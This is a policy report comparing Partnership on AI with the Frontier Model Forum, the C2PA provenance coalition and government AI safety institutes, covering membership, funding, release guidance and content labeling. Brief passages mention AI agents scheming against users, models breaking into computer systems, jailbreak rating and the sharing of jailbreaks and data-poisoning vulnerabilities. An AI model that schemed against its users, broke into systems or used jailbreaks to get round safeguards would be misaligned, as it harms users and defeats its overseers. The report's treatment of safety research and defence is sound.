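# How Partnership on AI relates to the Frontier Model Forum, the C2PA standards coalition and government AI safety institutes

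## What are these bodies, and who belongs to more than one of them?

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that writes voluntary guidance on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Its members, which it calls Partners, include technology companies, universities, news organizations, charities and civil society groups. It had 142 Partners in June 2026, according to PAI's *Our Partners*.

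Several narrower bodies now work on some of the same issues as Partnership on AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a technical standard for recording where a media file came from. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of six companies that build or deploy the most capable AI models. AI safety institutes are government offices that study and test such models. Many of the same companies deal with all of them.

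### Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded PAI in 2016 with people from universities and civil society organizations. Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft paid for the early years with multi-year grants, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Apple joined the board in January 2017, when Tom Gruber, who worked on its voice assistant Siri, became one of the first trustees, as THE Journal's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reports.

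Partnership on AI (PAI) is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers organizations that serve the public rather than their own members. Donations to PAI are tax-deductible, but it may not campaign for political candidates and may lobby only within limits. In 2024 comments on a draft report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and voluntary standards, PAI wrote, "We are not an industry or trade group nor an advocacy organization."

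PAI's legal form and board fit that description better than its funding does. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a 2025 grant of $750,000 over a little more than three years. PAI's income also varies from year to year. In 2023 it took in $6.46 million and spent $8.00 million. In 2024 it took in $9.02 million and spent $8.37 million, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026).

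Every for-profit Partner makes an annual contribution. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support, which donors cannot tie to a particular program. This keeps a company from paying for a report it would like to see. It does less to reduce PAI's dependence on companies, since an organization that gets half its income from them would be hurt by losing a few big donors, whatever the terms of their gifts.

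PAI's bylaws also require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from nonprofit organizations. The board started with six of each, and Google and DeepMind share a seat. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, which predates changes in 2025 and 2026, lists 18 directors. Nine came from companies and nine from nonprofits, counting the BBC, a public broadcaster, as a nonprofit. Directors approve the overall strategy and vote on Partner applications, but they do not decide the conclusions of individual projects.

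Partnership on AI's chair no longer comes from one of its founding companies. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the first chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him in October 2023, as Partnership on AI (2023) announced. Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, became chair in 2026.

PAI's staff bring Partners and outside experts together, often through a steering committee for one subject, and draft guidance from what they hear. They then try to get organizations to use the guidance and report how that went. Eighteen supporting organizations wrote case studies for PAI's framework on synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered). The last round came from Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa.

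Partners can adopt PAI's guidance, attend meetings or run a pilot, among other activities. PAI has no means of enforcing the guidance. It also does not speak for its Partners, and its comments to NIST included a note that they did not reflect the view of any particular Partner.

### The standards coalition, the company forum and the government institutes

C2PA is the oldest of the other bodies. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes photo-authentication tools, launched it on February 22, 2021, according to C2PA's *News*. It is legally a project of the Joint Development Foundation, an arm of the Linux Foundation that gives standards groups a ready-made structure. C2PA has three levels of membership (C2PA, 2025). Anyone can join as a Contributor, General members apply, and Steering members are invited. Under the membership agreement that the Linux Foundation hosts, each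 Steering member picks its own representative on the steering committee, which approves the technical working groups. These groups write the specification for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and later changes.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the tax category for business leagues, and is funded by fees from its member firms, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Such leagues may lobby, though the Forum says it does not. Only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale may join. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Members must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models, and have review processes that can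 delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership*. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports released by the end of July 2026. The Forum is smaller than PAI, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

AI safety institutes are parts of governments, so they have no members. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and other countries, including South Korea, followed. The institutes test models, do research and publish technical guidance, and most have no power to regulate. The American one is part of NIST and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Outside organizations could formally take part in its work through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST set up in February 2024 with more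 than 200 members.

### Who belongs to what

The table compares thirteen organizations across the bodies' own lists. The PAI column follows the Partner list in its 2025 annual report, published in March 2026. The Forum column is dated to its latest annual report, and the Forum's publications page shows no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The steering committee column comes from C2PA's *Membership* as of November 25, 2026, and the last column comes from NIST's list of the consortium's first cohort.

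| Organization | PAI (2025 list) | Frontier Model Forum (December 2025) | C2PA steering committee (November 2026) | AISIC first cohort (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google / Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
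| Adobe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BBC | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intel | Yes | No | No (Contributor) | Yes |
| Sony | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Truepic | No | No | Yes | No |
| TikTok | No | No | Yes | No |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear in every column of the table. These five of the Forum's six members are PAI Partners and sit on C2PA's steering committee, and all six Forum members were in AISIC. Eight of the steering committee's eleven members are PAI Partners. The exceptions are TikTok, Truepic and the advertising group Publicis, which the table leaves out. Six of the eleven were in AISIC's first cohort.

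The overlap is a much smaller share of PAI, whose 2025 list has about 140 names. The Forum's five companies make up about 4% of them. Most of the rest are universities, foundations, charities and advocacy groups, which cannot join the Forum. AISIC was more open to them. At least 18 organizations on PAI's 2025 list were in the consortium's first cohort, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the research institute Data & Society. That count leaves out universities that appear on the two lists through different departments.

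C2PA includes some such groups below its steering committee. The Associated Press and WITNESS, which supports the use of video in human rights work, are General members of C2PA and Partners of PAI.

The bodies also join one another. PAI is a Contributor member of C2PA, and both PAI and the Forum were in AISIC under their own names. The Korea AI Safety Institute, a government institute, joined PAI in 2025 as one of ten new Partners.

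Anthropic is the exception among the leading developers. It helped found the Forum and was in AISIC, but it is missing from PAI's 2025 list and from every level of C2PA membership. It is also absent from PAI's recent announcements of new Partners, which include a group of three with Mastercard, a later group of ten with the Korean institute, and five organizations added in 2026, among them MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. This makes a recent PAI membership unlikely but does not rule out an earlier one.

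Apple has a different pattern. It has supported PAI since the early years and joined AISIC, yet belongs to neither the Forum nor C2PA.

Most of the overlap between the Forum and C2PA dates from 2024. Of the Forum's present members, only Microsoft was on C2PA's steering committee before that year. Google joined the committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum that May. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had by then supported PAI for years, and they stayed on its Partner list after joining the other two bodies.

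Companies also move between membership levels. Intel, a founder of C2PA, is now a Contributor, as is X, which joined the steering committee as Twitter in May 2021. TikTok moved up from General to Steering member in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). A count from one year can therefore be wrong the next, and the AISIC column shows membership as of early 2024.

### What shared membership is evidence of

Membership in two of these bodies shows that a company thought both worth joining. It is weaker evidence that the bodies coordinate, because a large company can send different people to each.

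The board rosters suggest that companies usually send different people to each body. Five companies have had directors on both PAI's and the Forum's boards, and only Microsoft is on record as sending the same person. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, joined PAI's board in 2024, according to PAI, and was on the Forum's board in the Forum's 2025 report. At Google DeepMind, Helen King, vice president of responsibility, was on PAI's board from 2025, according to PAI, while Owen Larter, who runs frontier policy and public affairs, was on the Forum's.

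For the other three companies the available rosters are from different dates, so the comparison is rougher:

- Amazon had Rohit Prasad at PAI and Nicole Foster at the Forum.
- Meta had Joelle Pineau, a research executive, at PAI and Polina Zvyagina, who directs AI policy and governance, at the Forum.
- OpenAI had Brittany Smith at PAI and Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, at the Forum.

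The BBC also has different people at PAI and C2PA, though both come from the same department. Aythora chairs PAI's board, while CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* listed Judy Parnall, head of standards and industry at BBC Research & Development, as the broadcaster's member of C2PA's steering committee. What PAI learns from a company's research staff may reach their policy colleagues on the Forum's board, but that depends on the company, and membership lists don't show whether it happens.

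The bodies also differ in how much they require of members. A PAI Partner makes an annual financial contribution but doesn't have to follow any of PAI's recommendations. Anyone can join C2PA at its lowest level, which helps explain why it has hundreds of Contributors, including many tiny firms. The Forum requires the most. Besides meeting the safety conditions, a member has to take part in its workshops and support its work financially for at least three years. Forum membership is therefore some evidence of how a company runs its safety reviews, while being a PAI Partner shows little more than willingness to take part in the discussion and help pay for it.

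Companies do not treat any of these memberships as exclusive. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google, fellow members of the Forum, on another body. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States.

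## How does PAI's role differ from that of the Frontier Model Forum?

PAI and the Frontier Model Forum both publish advice on releasing advanced AI models safely. PAI writes its advice with academics and civil society groups as well as companies, and covers a wide range of harms. The Forum's advice comes mainly from its six member companies and concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum also runs a confidential channel for members to warn one another, and a fund for safety research.

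### The promise to work with PAI

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, they said it would build on the work of existing groups. Their joint statement, which Google's *Frontier Model Forum* reproduces, said the Forum would "explore ways to collaborate with and support" PAI and the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The companies made a similar promise that October, when they hired Chris Meserole from the Brookings Institution as the Forum's first executive director. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* says they were excited to "deepen our engagements" with PAI, MLCommons and others.

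No joint project by PAI and the Forum appears to have followed. In its 2025 annual report, the Forum thanks outside experts and partners in general terms but does not mention PAI. Its current mission statement does not mention PAI either, although an older page on its website said the Forum aimed to support and engage with PAI and MLCommons.

PAI's *AI Safety in Practice* describes an online workshop on testing general-purpose AI that PAI and MLCommons held in October 2024. Participants discussed keeping part of each test private, so that developers could not train their models on the questions. They also agreed that companies that adapt a model or build it into products should share the work of testing with the original developer. MLCommons became a PAI Partner in April 2026.

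The Forum's purpose narrowed after the launch, which may help explain why little came of the promise. One of its four original objectives was to support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum now lists three mandates: best practices and standards, safety science, and information sharing. All three focus mainly on large risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. PAI does some work in this area, but most of its Partners have no expertise in it.

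### Two kinds of advice on releasing a model

PAI began its work on model releases before the Forum existed. In early 2023 it started a discussion among companies, researchers and civil society groups about protocols for deploying large models (Partnership on AI, *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*). PAI released the resulting *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

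A developer using the guidance first says how capable its model is, from a specialized tool to a frontier model, and then how it plans to release it. The developer might publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), offer access through an online service, share the model for research or keep it inside the company. The guidance lists recommended practices for each combination of capability and release plan.

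A company can restrict or withdraw an online service but cannot take back model weights that other people have downloaded. PAI therefore advised developers of frontier models to test for dangerous capabilities and begin with a staged release before sharing weights. Its recommendations also cover environmental impact, effects on jobs and the treatment of workers who label training data. The Forum's workstreams include none of these subjects.

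PAI later extended this work to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and divided responsibility among the original developer, companies that adapt the model, sites that host it and companies that build it into products. This is useful to firms that cannot join the Forum, mostly because they do not develop frontier models.

The Forum's publications cover fewer problems than PAI's, in more depth. Its technical reports explain how to carry out a safety framework, the published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Four reports cover capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments, and a fifth, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks. The Forum's shorter issue briefs include one on basic security for AI developers (July 2024) and one on when a model's biological capabilities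 call for more testing or stronger safeguards (May 2025). By 2026 the Forum had added a nuclear workstream to those on biology, cyber risk, security and safety frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum's recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Assessors score a cyber jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it. Security teams can then fix the most dangerous ones first. PAI's advice to test models and restrict unsafe uses is more general and leaves such decisions to the developer.

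### The sharing agreement and the AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary, and only members can take part, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data.
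- Threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including information about who is behind them.
- "Capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's ability to act autonomously.

The agreement also limits what a company may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety tests, safeguards, threat detection and safety research. All nine are for safety and security, so a company may not use a rival's warning simply to make its own model more capable. The Forum also set up legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

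The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchanges led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't say how many or name any model that changed as a result. Withholding these details is understandable when the material is sensitive, but outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved without them.

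The AI Safety Fund is more open to inspection. The four founding companies launched it in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They committed more than $10 million, and the Forum's 2025 report puts the total at $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In its second, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. PAI is not among those 11, which include the University of Toronto and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users.

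Control of the fund has moved closer to the companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. One of the fund's purposes is to support independent evaluations of frontier models, many of which are made by the Forum's member companies.

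### A dangerous capability found before release

Shortly before a launch, a company might learn from the Virology Capabilities Test that its new model can help people with little training solve practical problems in virus experiments. The nonprofit SecureBio developed the test, a set of 322 questions, with a grant from the AI Safety Fund.

PAI would give the company public advice on the release as a whole. If the company had planned to publish the weights, PAI's guidance would recommend a staged release, starting with restricted access. The guidance also calls for outside evaluation, documentation for companies that build on the model, and monitoring after release. PAI could bring the company together with biologists and civil society groups to discuss the general problem. PAI has no known equivalent of the Forum's legal arrangements for passing a confidential finding to rivals.

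The Forum would help more with the biological finding itself. The company could compare its results with the Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds. It could then use a March 2025 brief on reporting test results, which sorts information into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. If the company were a member, it could also report the finding to the other five members as a capability of concern, so they could check their own models for the same problem and strengthen their safeguards.

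Developers outside the Forum can read the briefs but have no right to use the channel. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

Neither organization could stop the release. The Forum requires its members to have review processes, but the company would still make the decision. The company could also ask a government AI safety institute to test the model.

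### Closed groups and broad ones

The case for a closed group is strongest for findings like this one. Publishing the details could help someone build a weapon, and a company may not want its competitors, regulators or customers to learn of a weakness before it has a fix. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing breaks down if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* similarly notes that a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share a safety result with other laboratories when they would not approve a public paper.

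The same commenter notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how or whether the Forum would enforce it. Outsiders also cannot question a decision to treat a finding as minor. The Forum recommends that sharing a finding should not automatically require a company to report it to a regulator, because such a duty would make companies share less. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings, and formal reporting for clearly defined incidents. That division is sensible if someone outside the companies defines a reportable incident and can check whether one has occurred, since without that check six companies could know about a serious problem and no regulator would.

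The Forum's governance includes fewer outsiders than its founders planned. In 2023 they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance lists only an executive director and a board of member representatives.

When the Forum launched, ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* (2023) quoted an expert who gave it almost no chance of success. The article also noted that Meta and Amazon's cloud business were missing. Both companies have since joined, but that doesn't address the broader criticism that AI developers are policing themselves.

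The Forum's closest thing to a reply came in June 2026, when its director told a US House subcommittee that he had joined because the world would need trusted channels to carry information about AI risks from industry to the public and policymakers (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum can cite its published reports, its support for third-party assessments and its request for outside comments on the jailbreak framework, open until December 21, 2026. These let outsiders improve what the Forum publishes, but its members still decide what to do with the comments, and outsiders have no part in the private exchanges.

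Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from PAI in October 2020 because it had not found that PAI changed how its member companies behaved. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position that PAI as a whole had not taken. PAI relies on agreement between companies and their critics, so it will struggle to adopt such a demand.

PAI defends its approach by arguing that safety policy needs input from everyone with a stake in AI, "not just technology companies and lawmakers" (*PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee*). This is a good reason to invite groups like Access Now, but it does not answer Access Now's complaint that companies listened without changing. PAI has since asked organizations to report how they apply some of its guidance. Such reports are better evidence of change than attendance at meetings, but a company's account of its own practice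 cannot show that it would have acted differently without PAI.

The Forum's weakness would be easier to fix than PAI's. The Forum could let a few trusted outsiders review its private exchanges without publishing the findings. PAI would find it harder to gain influence over companies because it depends on their voluntary participation and their money.

### Newer groups and pledges

Meta and IBM launched another group, the AI Alliance, in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members, including companies, universities and research organizations. It promotes open AI development, in which developers share models and tools for others to use and modify. Like PAI, it has a mixed membership, but it formed around a shared position on openness. PAI's guidance treats openness as one way of releasing a model, with its own benefits and risks.

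The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is closer to the Forum's work. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies modeled the AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as Hassabis had proposed. They first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, which most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join. The companies, by contrast, planned to run the AI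 body without government oversight, and the reports do not specify what enforcement powers it would have.

The proposed authority would still do more than either PAI or the Forum does now. It would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, set rules for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications outside auditors need, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The working group was also discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISI, the US government institute, does now.

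Some Forum members disagree about the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta refused to join, the standards body would cover fewer leading developers than the Forum does. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026, and published accounts of the plan mention no role for PAI or civil society groups.

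On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. Four of the six signatories belong to the Forum, whose other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

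The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into computer systems. Independent auditors are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on its controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement came with no means of enforcement and that Trump called it "morally binding".

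Reactions to the commitment were divided over self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

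If companies let outside auditors examine their models and internal controls, those auditors would have more access under this plan than Partners get by joining PAI. Civil society groups might do some of the auditing, but Duball does not describe a role for them in choosing the auditors or setting the rules, and does not mention PAI.

The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the latest company pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, after King Charles III brought AI developers and others together in Scotland. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to the ten principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026). PAI was founded to do this kind of work, bringing companies and outsiders together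 to write voluntary principles, but the companies did it through another nonprofit.

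## How does PAI's guidance on AI-generated media fit with the C2PA standard?

The C2PA standard specifies how software makers can attach a signed history to a media file. PAI's guidance covers when people and companies should tell an audience that media is synthetic, how to explain it, and how to respond when someone uses synthetic media to cause harm. PAI names C2PA's standard as one way to follow its advice, so a company can adopt both. Combining them is hardest on social platforms, which have to turn a technical record into a label that people understand.

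### How Content Credentials work

A Content Credential begins with assertions, which are statements about a file, such as when a program made an image or which AI model it used. One assertion must contain a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's data. If someone alters the image or attaches the credential to a different image, the hash no longer matches.

The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key, a code that only the signer should have. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, as C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains. The manifest can be stored in the file or elsewhere, such as in the cloud.

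To check the file, another program recalculates the hash and tests the signature. It also checks who issued the signer's certificate, which connects the signer's key to a company or product. C2PA's system relies on a trust list of approved issuers, called certificate authorities. If the signer's authority is not on the list, the signature may still be valid, but the program should not present the signer as trusted.

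When someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest with a new hash and signature. This manifest begins with an "opened" action that points back to the earlier version, then lists the changes. After several edits, a viewer can follow the manifests back to the original if every program used supported the standard.

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file or the record since, but not that the signer told the truth. A photographer could stage a scene, photograph it and sign the result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, states that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true".

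### PAI's framework for synthetic media

PAI released its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media in February 2023, after hearing from more than 100 organizations and experts. The framework gives separate advice to those who build the tools for making synthetic media, those who create media with them and those who distribute it. A social media company can belong to all three groups.

PAI distinguishes direct disclosure, which people can see or hear, such as a caption or spoken disclaimer, from indirect disclosure, which machines read, such as signed metadata. *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* gives the C2PA standard as an example of indirect disclosure. PAI asks for both kinds where appropriate, and wants them to be accurate and hard to forge.

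The framework also covers consent and harmful uses, which no file format can settle. A sexual deepfake made without the person's consent, for example, could carry a valid C2PA manifest. PAI asks creators to explain how they got consent from the people they depict, and it lists harms such as fraud, blackmail and deceiving voters.

The framework's supporters include Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok, Truepic and the dating app Bumble. PAI required each of them to write a case study, but it does not audit or certify anyone, and it compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws. C2PA does check products, through a conformance program that opened in June 2025 and keeps a public registry of the products and certificate authorities that meet its requirements. A product can meet these requirements and still display its records to users in a confusing way.

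### One image, from generator to platform

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded train station. If the generator supports C2PA, the image's manifest contains a "created" action with the time, the name of the software and a code meaning that a trained model made the whole image. The company can also include the model's name and the prompt. PAI asks the company to build in this kind of indirect disclosure and to publish rules on how people may use the tool. If the generator adds no marks, programs that later handle the image have little evidence of how it was made.

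The person then opens the picture in a photo editor, removes a few objects and adds a logo that makes it look like a news photograph. If the editor supports C2PA, it records these as human edits to an AI-generated original. When AI makes the changes, the editor can also record which parts of the picture were altered. PAI asks the creator to disclose synthetic elements, especially when knowing about them would change how people see the picture. This covers a fake news photograph, but a person who wants to deceive will ignore the advice.

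Such a person can also remove the manifest. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and some software strips metadata when it saves or uploads a file. A missing manifest proves nothing by itself, because many genuine photographs do not have one.

When the picture reaches a social platform, the platform can use C2PA to read any manifest that remains, and it decides whether to preserve the manifest and what to show users. PAI asks platforms that confidently detect synthetic media to tell users, and to label, demote or remove harmful examples. If someone has stripped the manifest, the platform may be able to find a stored copy using an invisible watermark, an identifier that the generator can hide in the pixels. Young and colleagues recommend combining manifests with watermarks because a watermark can survive when the metadata is lost.

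Labels can also mislead people about real pictures. If the flood was real and the photographer used AI only to remove a lamppost, a "made with AI" label could lead people to dismiss the flood as fake. C2PA has different codes for images that AI generated and images that AI altered. But in C2PA's own example of an existing picture that AI enhanced, the edit carries the code for full generation. To label that picture correctly, a platform also has to read the "opened" action, which shows that there was an earlier picture.

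Someone could cause this confusion on purpose through what Young and colleagues call "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. One remedy they propose is to show viewers which parts of a picture were edited. They also want platforms to let users download or explore the full manifest.

TikTok has a role in both PAI's guidance and the C2PA standard. It wrote one of PAI's first case studies, and in July it moved up to C2PA's steering committee. C2PA said TikTok would bring its experience of using Content Credentials to the technical specifications.

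### What PAI's case studies found

The first ten case studies came out in March 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*. Five more followed in November 2024, all about direct disclosure. They show that the wording of a label matters a great deal. Meta revised its approach after creators who had made only minor changes complained that their content was labeled "made with AI" (Partnership on AI, 2024).

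Claire Leibowicz, PAI's head of AI and media integrity, said in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that people cared less about basic color correction than about edits that changed the meaning of an image or deceived them. PAI therefore recommended a better definition of a "material" use of AI, and descriptive context for all media, whether or not AI was involved. Content Credentials suit this second recommendation well, since cameras and ordinary editing programs can add them too.

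Microsoft's case study described how LinkedIn, its professional network, used the C2PA standard to give users more context. According to Partnership on AI's summary, Truepic wrote about Project Providence, in which it worked with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine. The project used direct and indirect disclosure to support prosecutors, who have time to examine a detailed record, unlike someone scrolling past a picture on a phone.

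The child safety nonprofit Thorn and researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that labels do little about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because the people who make it will not label it. A disclosure might help investigators decide what to look at first, but preventing the harm requires earlier action, such as limiting what models can produce.

The last three studies came out in March 2025. Google explained how its research had informed its approach to direct disclosure. Meedan, a technology nonprofit, analyzed harmful synthetic media that an investigation had found in South Asia. Code for Africa examined a South African opposition party's video of the national flag burning, which the country's president condemned. According to Partnership on AI, Code for Africa argued that disclosure by the video's creator could have reduced the harm and kept attention on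 the party's message. That is uncertain, since people were angry about the burning flag, which a label would not have removed.

Four of these eight studies came from members of C2PA's steering committee: Google, Meta, Microsoft and Truepic. The companies wrote about their own products or projects, and Truepic sells the kind of technology it described. PAI is not entirely detached either, since it takes money from several of these companies and is a C2PA member. In an interview on the website of an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, Leibowicz called PAI a "neutral third party" and said it had helped spread the C2PA standard.

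The studies are still useful where companies admit to problems, as Meta did, and where outside groups such as Thorn explain what labels cannot do. They are much weaker evidence that Content Credentials work. Showing that would take independent tests of whether people notice the records, understand them and make better judgments.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has put parts of both approaches into its rules. Its AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output so that machines can detect it. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must tell the audience that the content is artificial. These duties began on August 2, 2026, with extra time until December 2 for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The voluntary Code explains how to comply. Companies that do not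 sign it must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) set out the final terms on June 10. Companies that sign generally have to add two hidden marks to images, audio and video: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs none. Signatories must also offer a free tool to detect their marks. By February 2, 2027, they must make these tools work together so that people do not have to try each company's detector in turn.

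The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's requirement for signed metadata. IPTC has a stake in the standard, since C2PA uses IPTC's codes to describe where media came from, but the Code itself says that signed metadata is the only kind of marking with established standards.

PAI took part in the working groups and commented on the drafts, as its *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* describes. The table compares PAI's main requests with the final text.

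| Subject | What PAI asked for | What the final Code says |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting | Signed metadata and watermarks; fingerprinting is optional |
| Marks built into the model | Keep a role for marking at this level | Optional but encouraged |
| Detectors that look for signs of AI without relying on marks | Different levels of access, to keep them from people trying to evade them | Optional; companies may restrict them to verified experts |
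| Visible labels | A standard icon that leads to more information | A label with the letters "AI"; the EU's own icon and a layer of further information are optional |
| Creative works | A public collection of case studies | Less intrusive labels, but no collection |
| User research | Studies of different groups, especially young and elderly people | The EU tested its icons in several countries; companies may do further studies |
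| Terminology | Definitions that match PAI's glossary | The Code has its own glossary |

The outcome on restricting detectors matched PAI's view, and the EU produced a common icon, though companies can use an equivalent. It is hard to say how much PAI influenced either result, because more than 187 participants took part and an earlier draft already included a common icon and at least two hidden marks.

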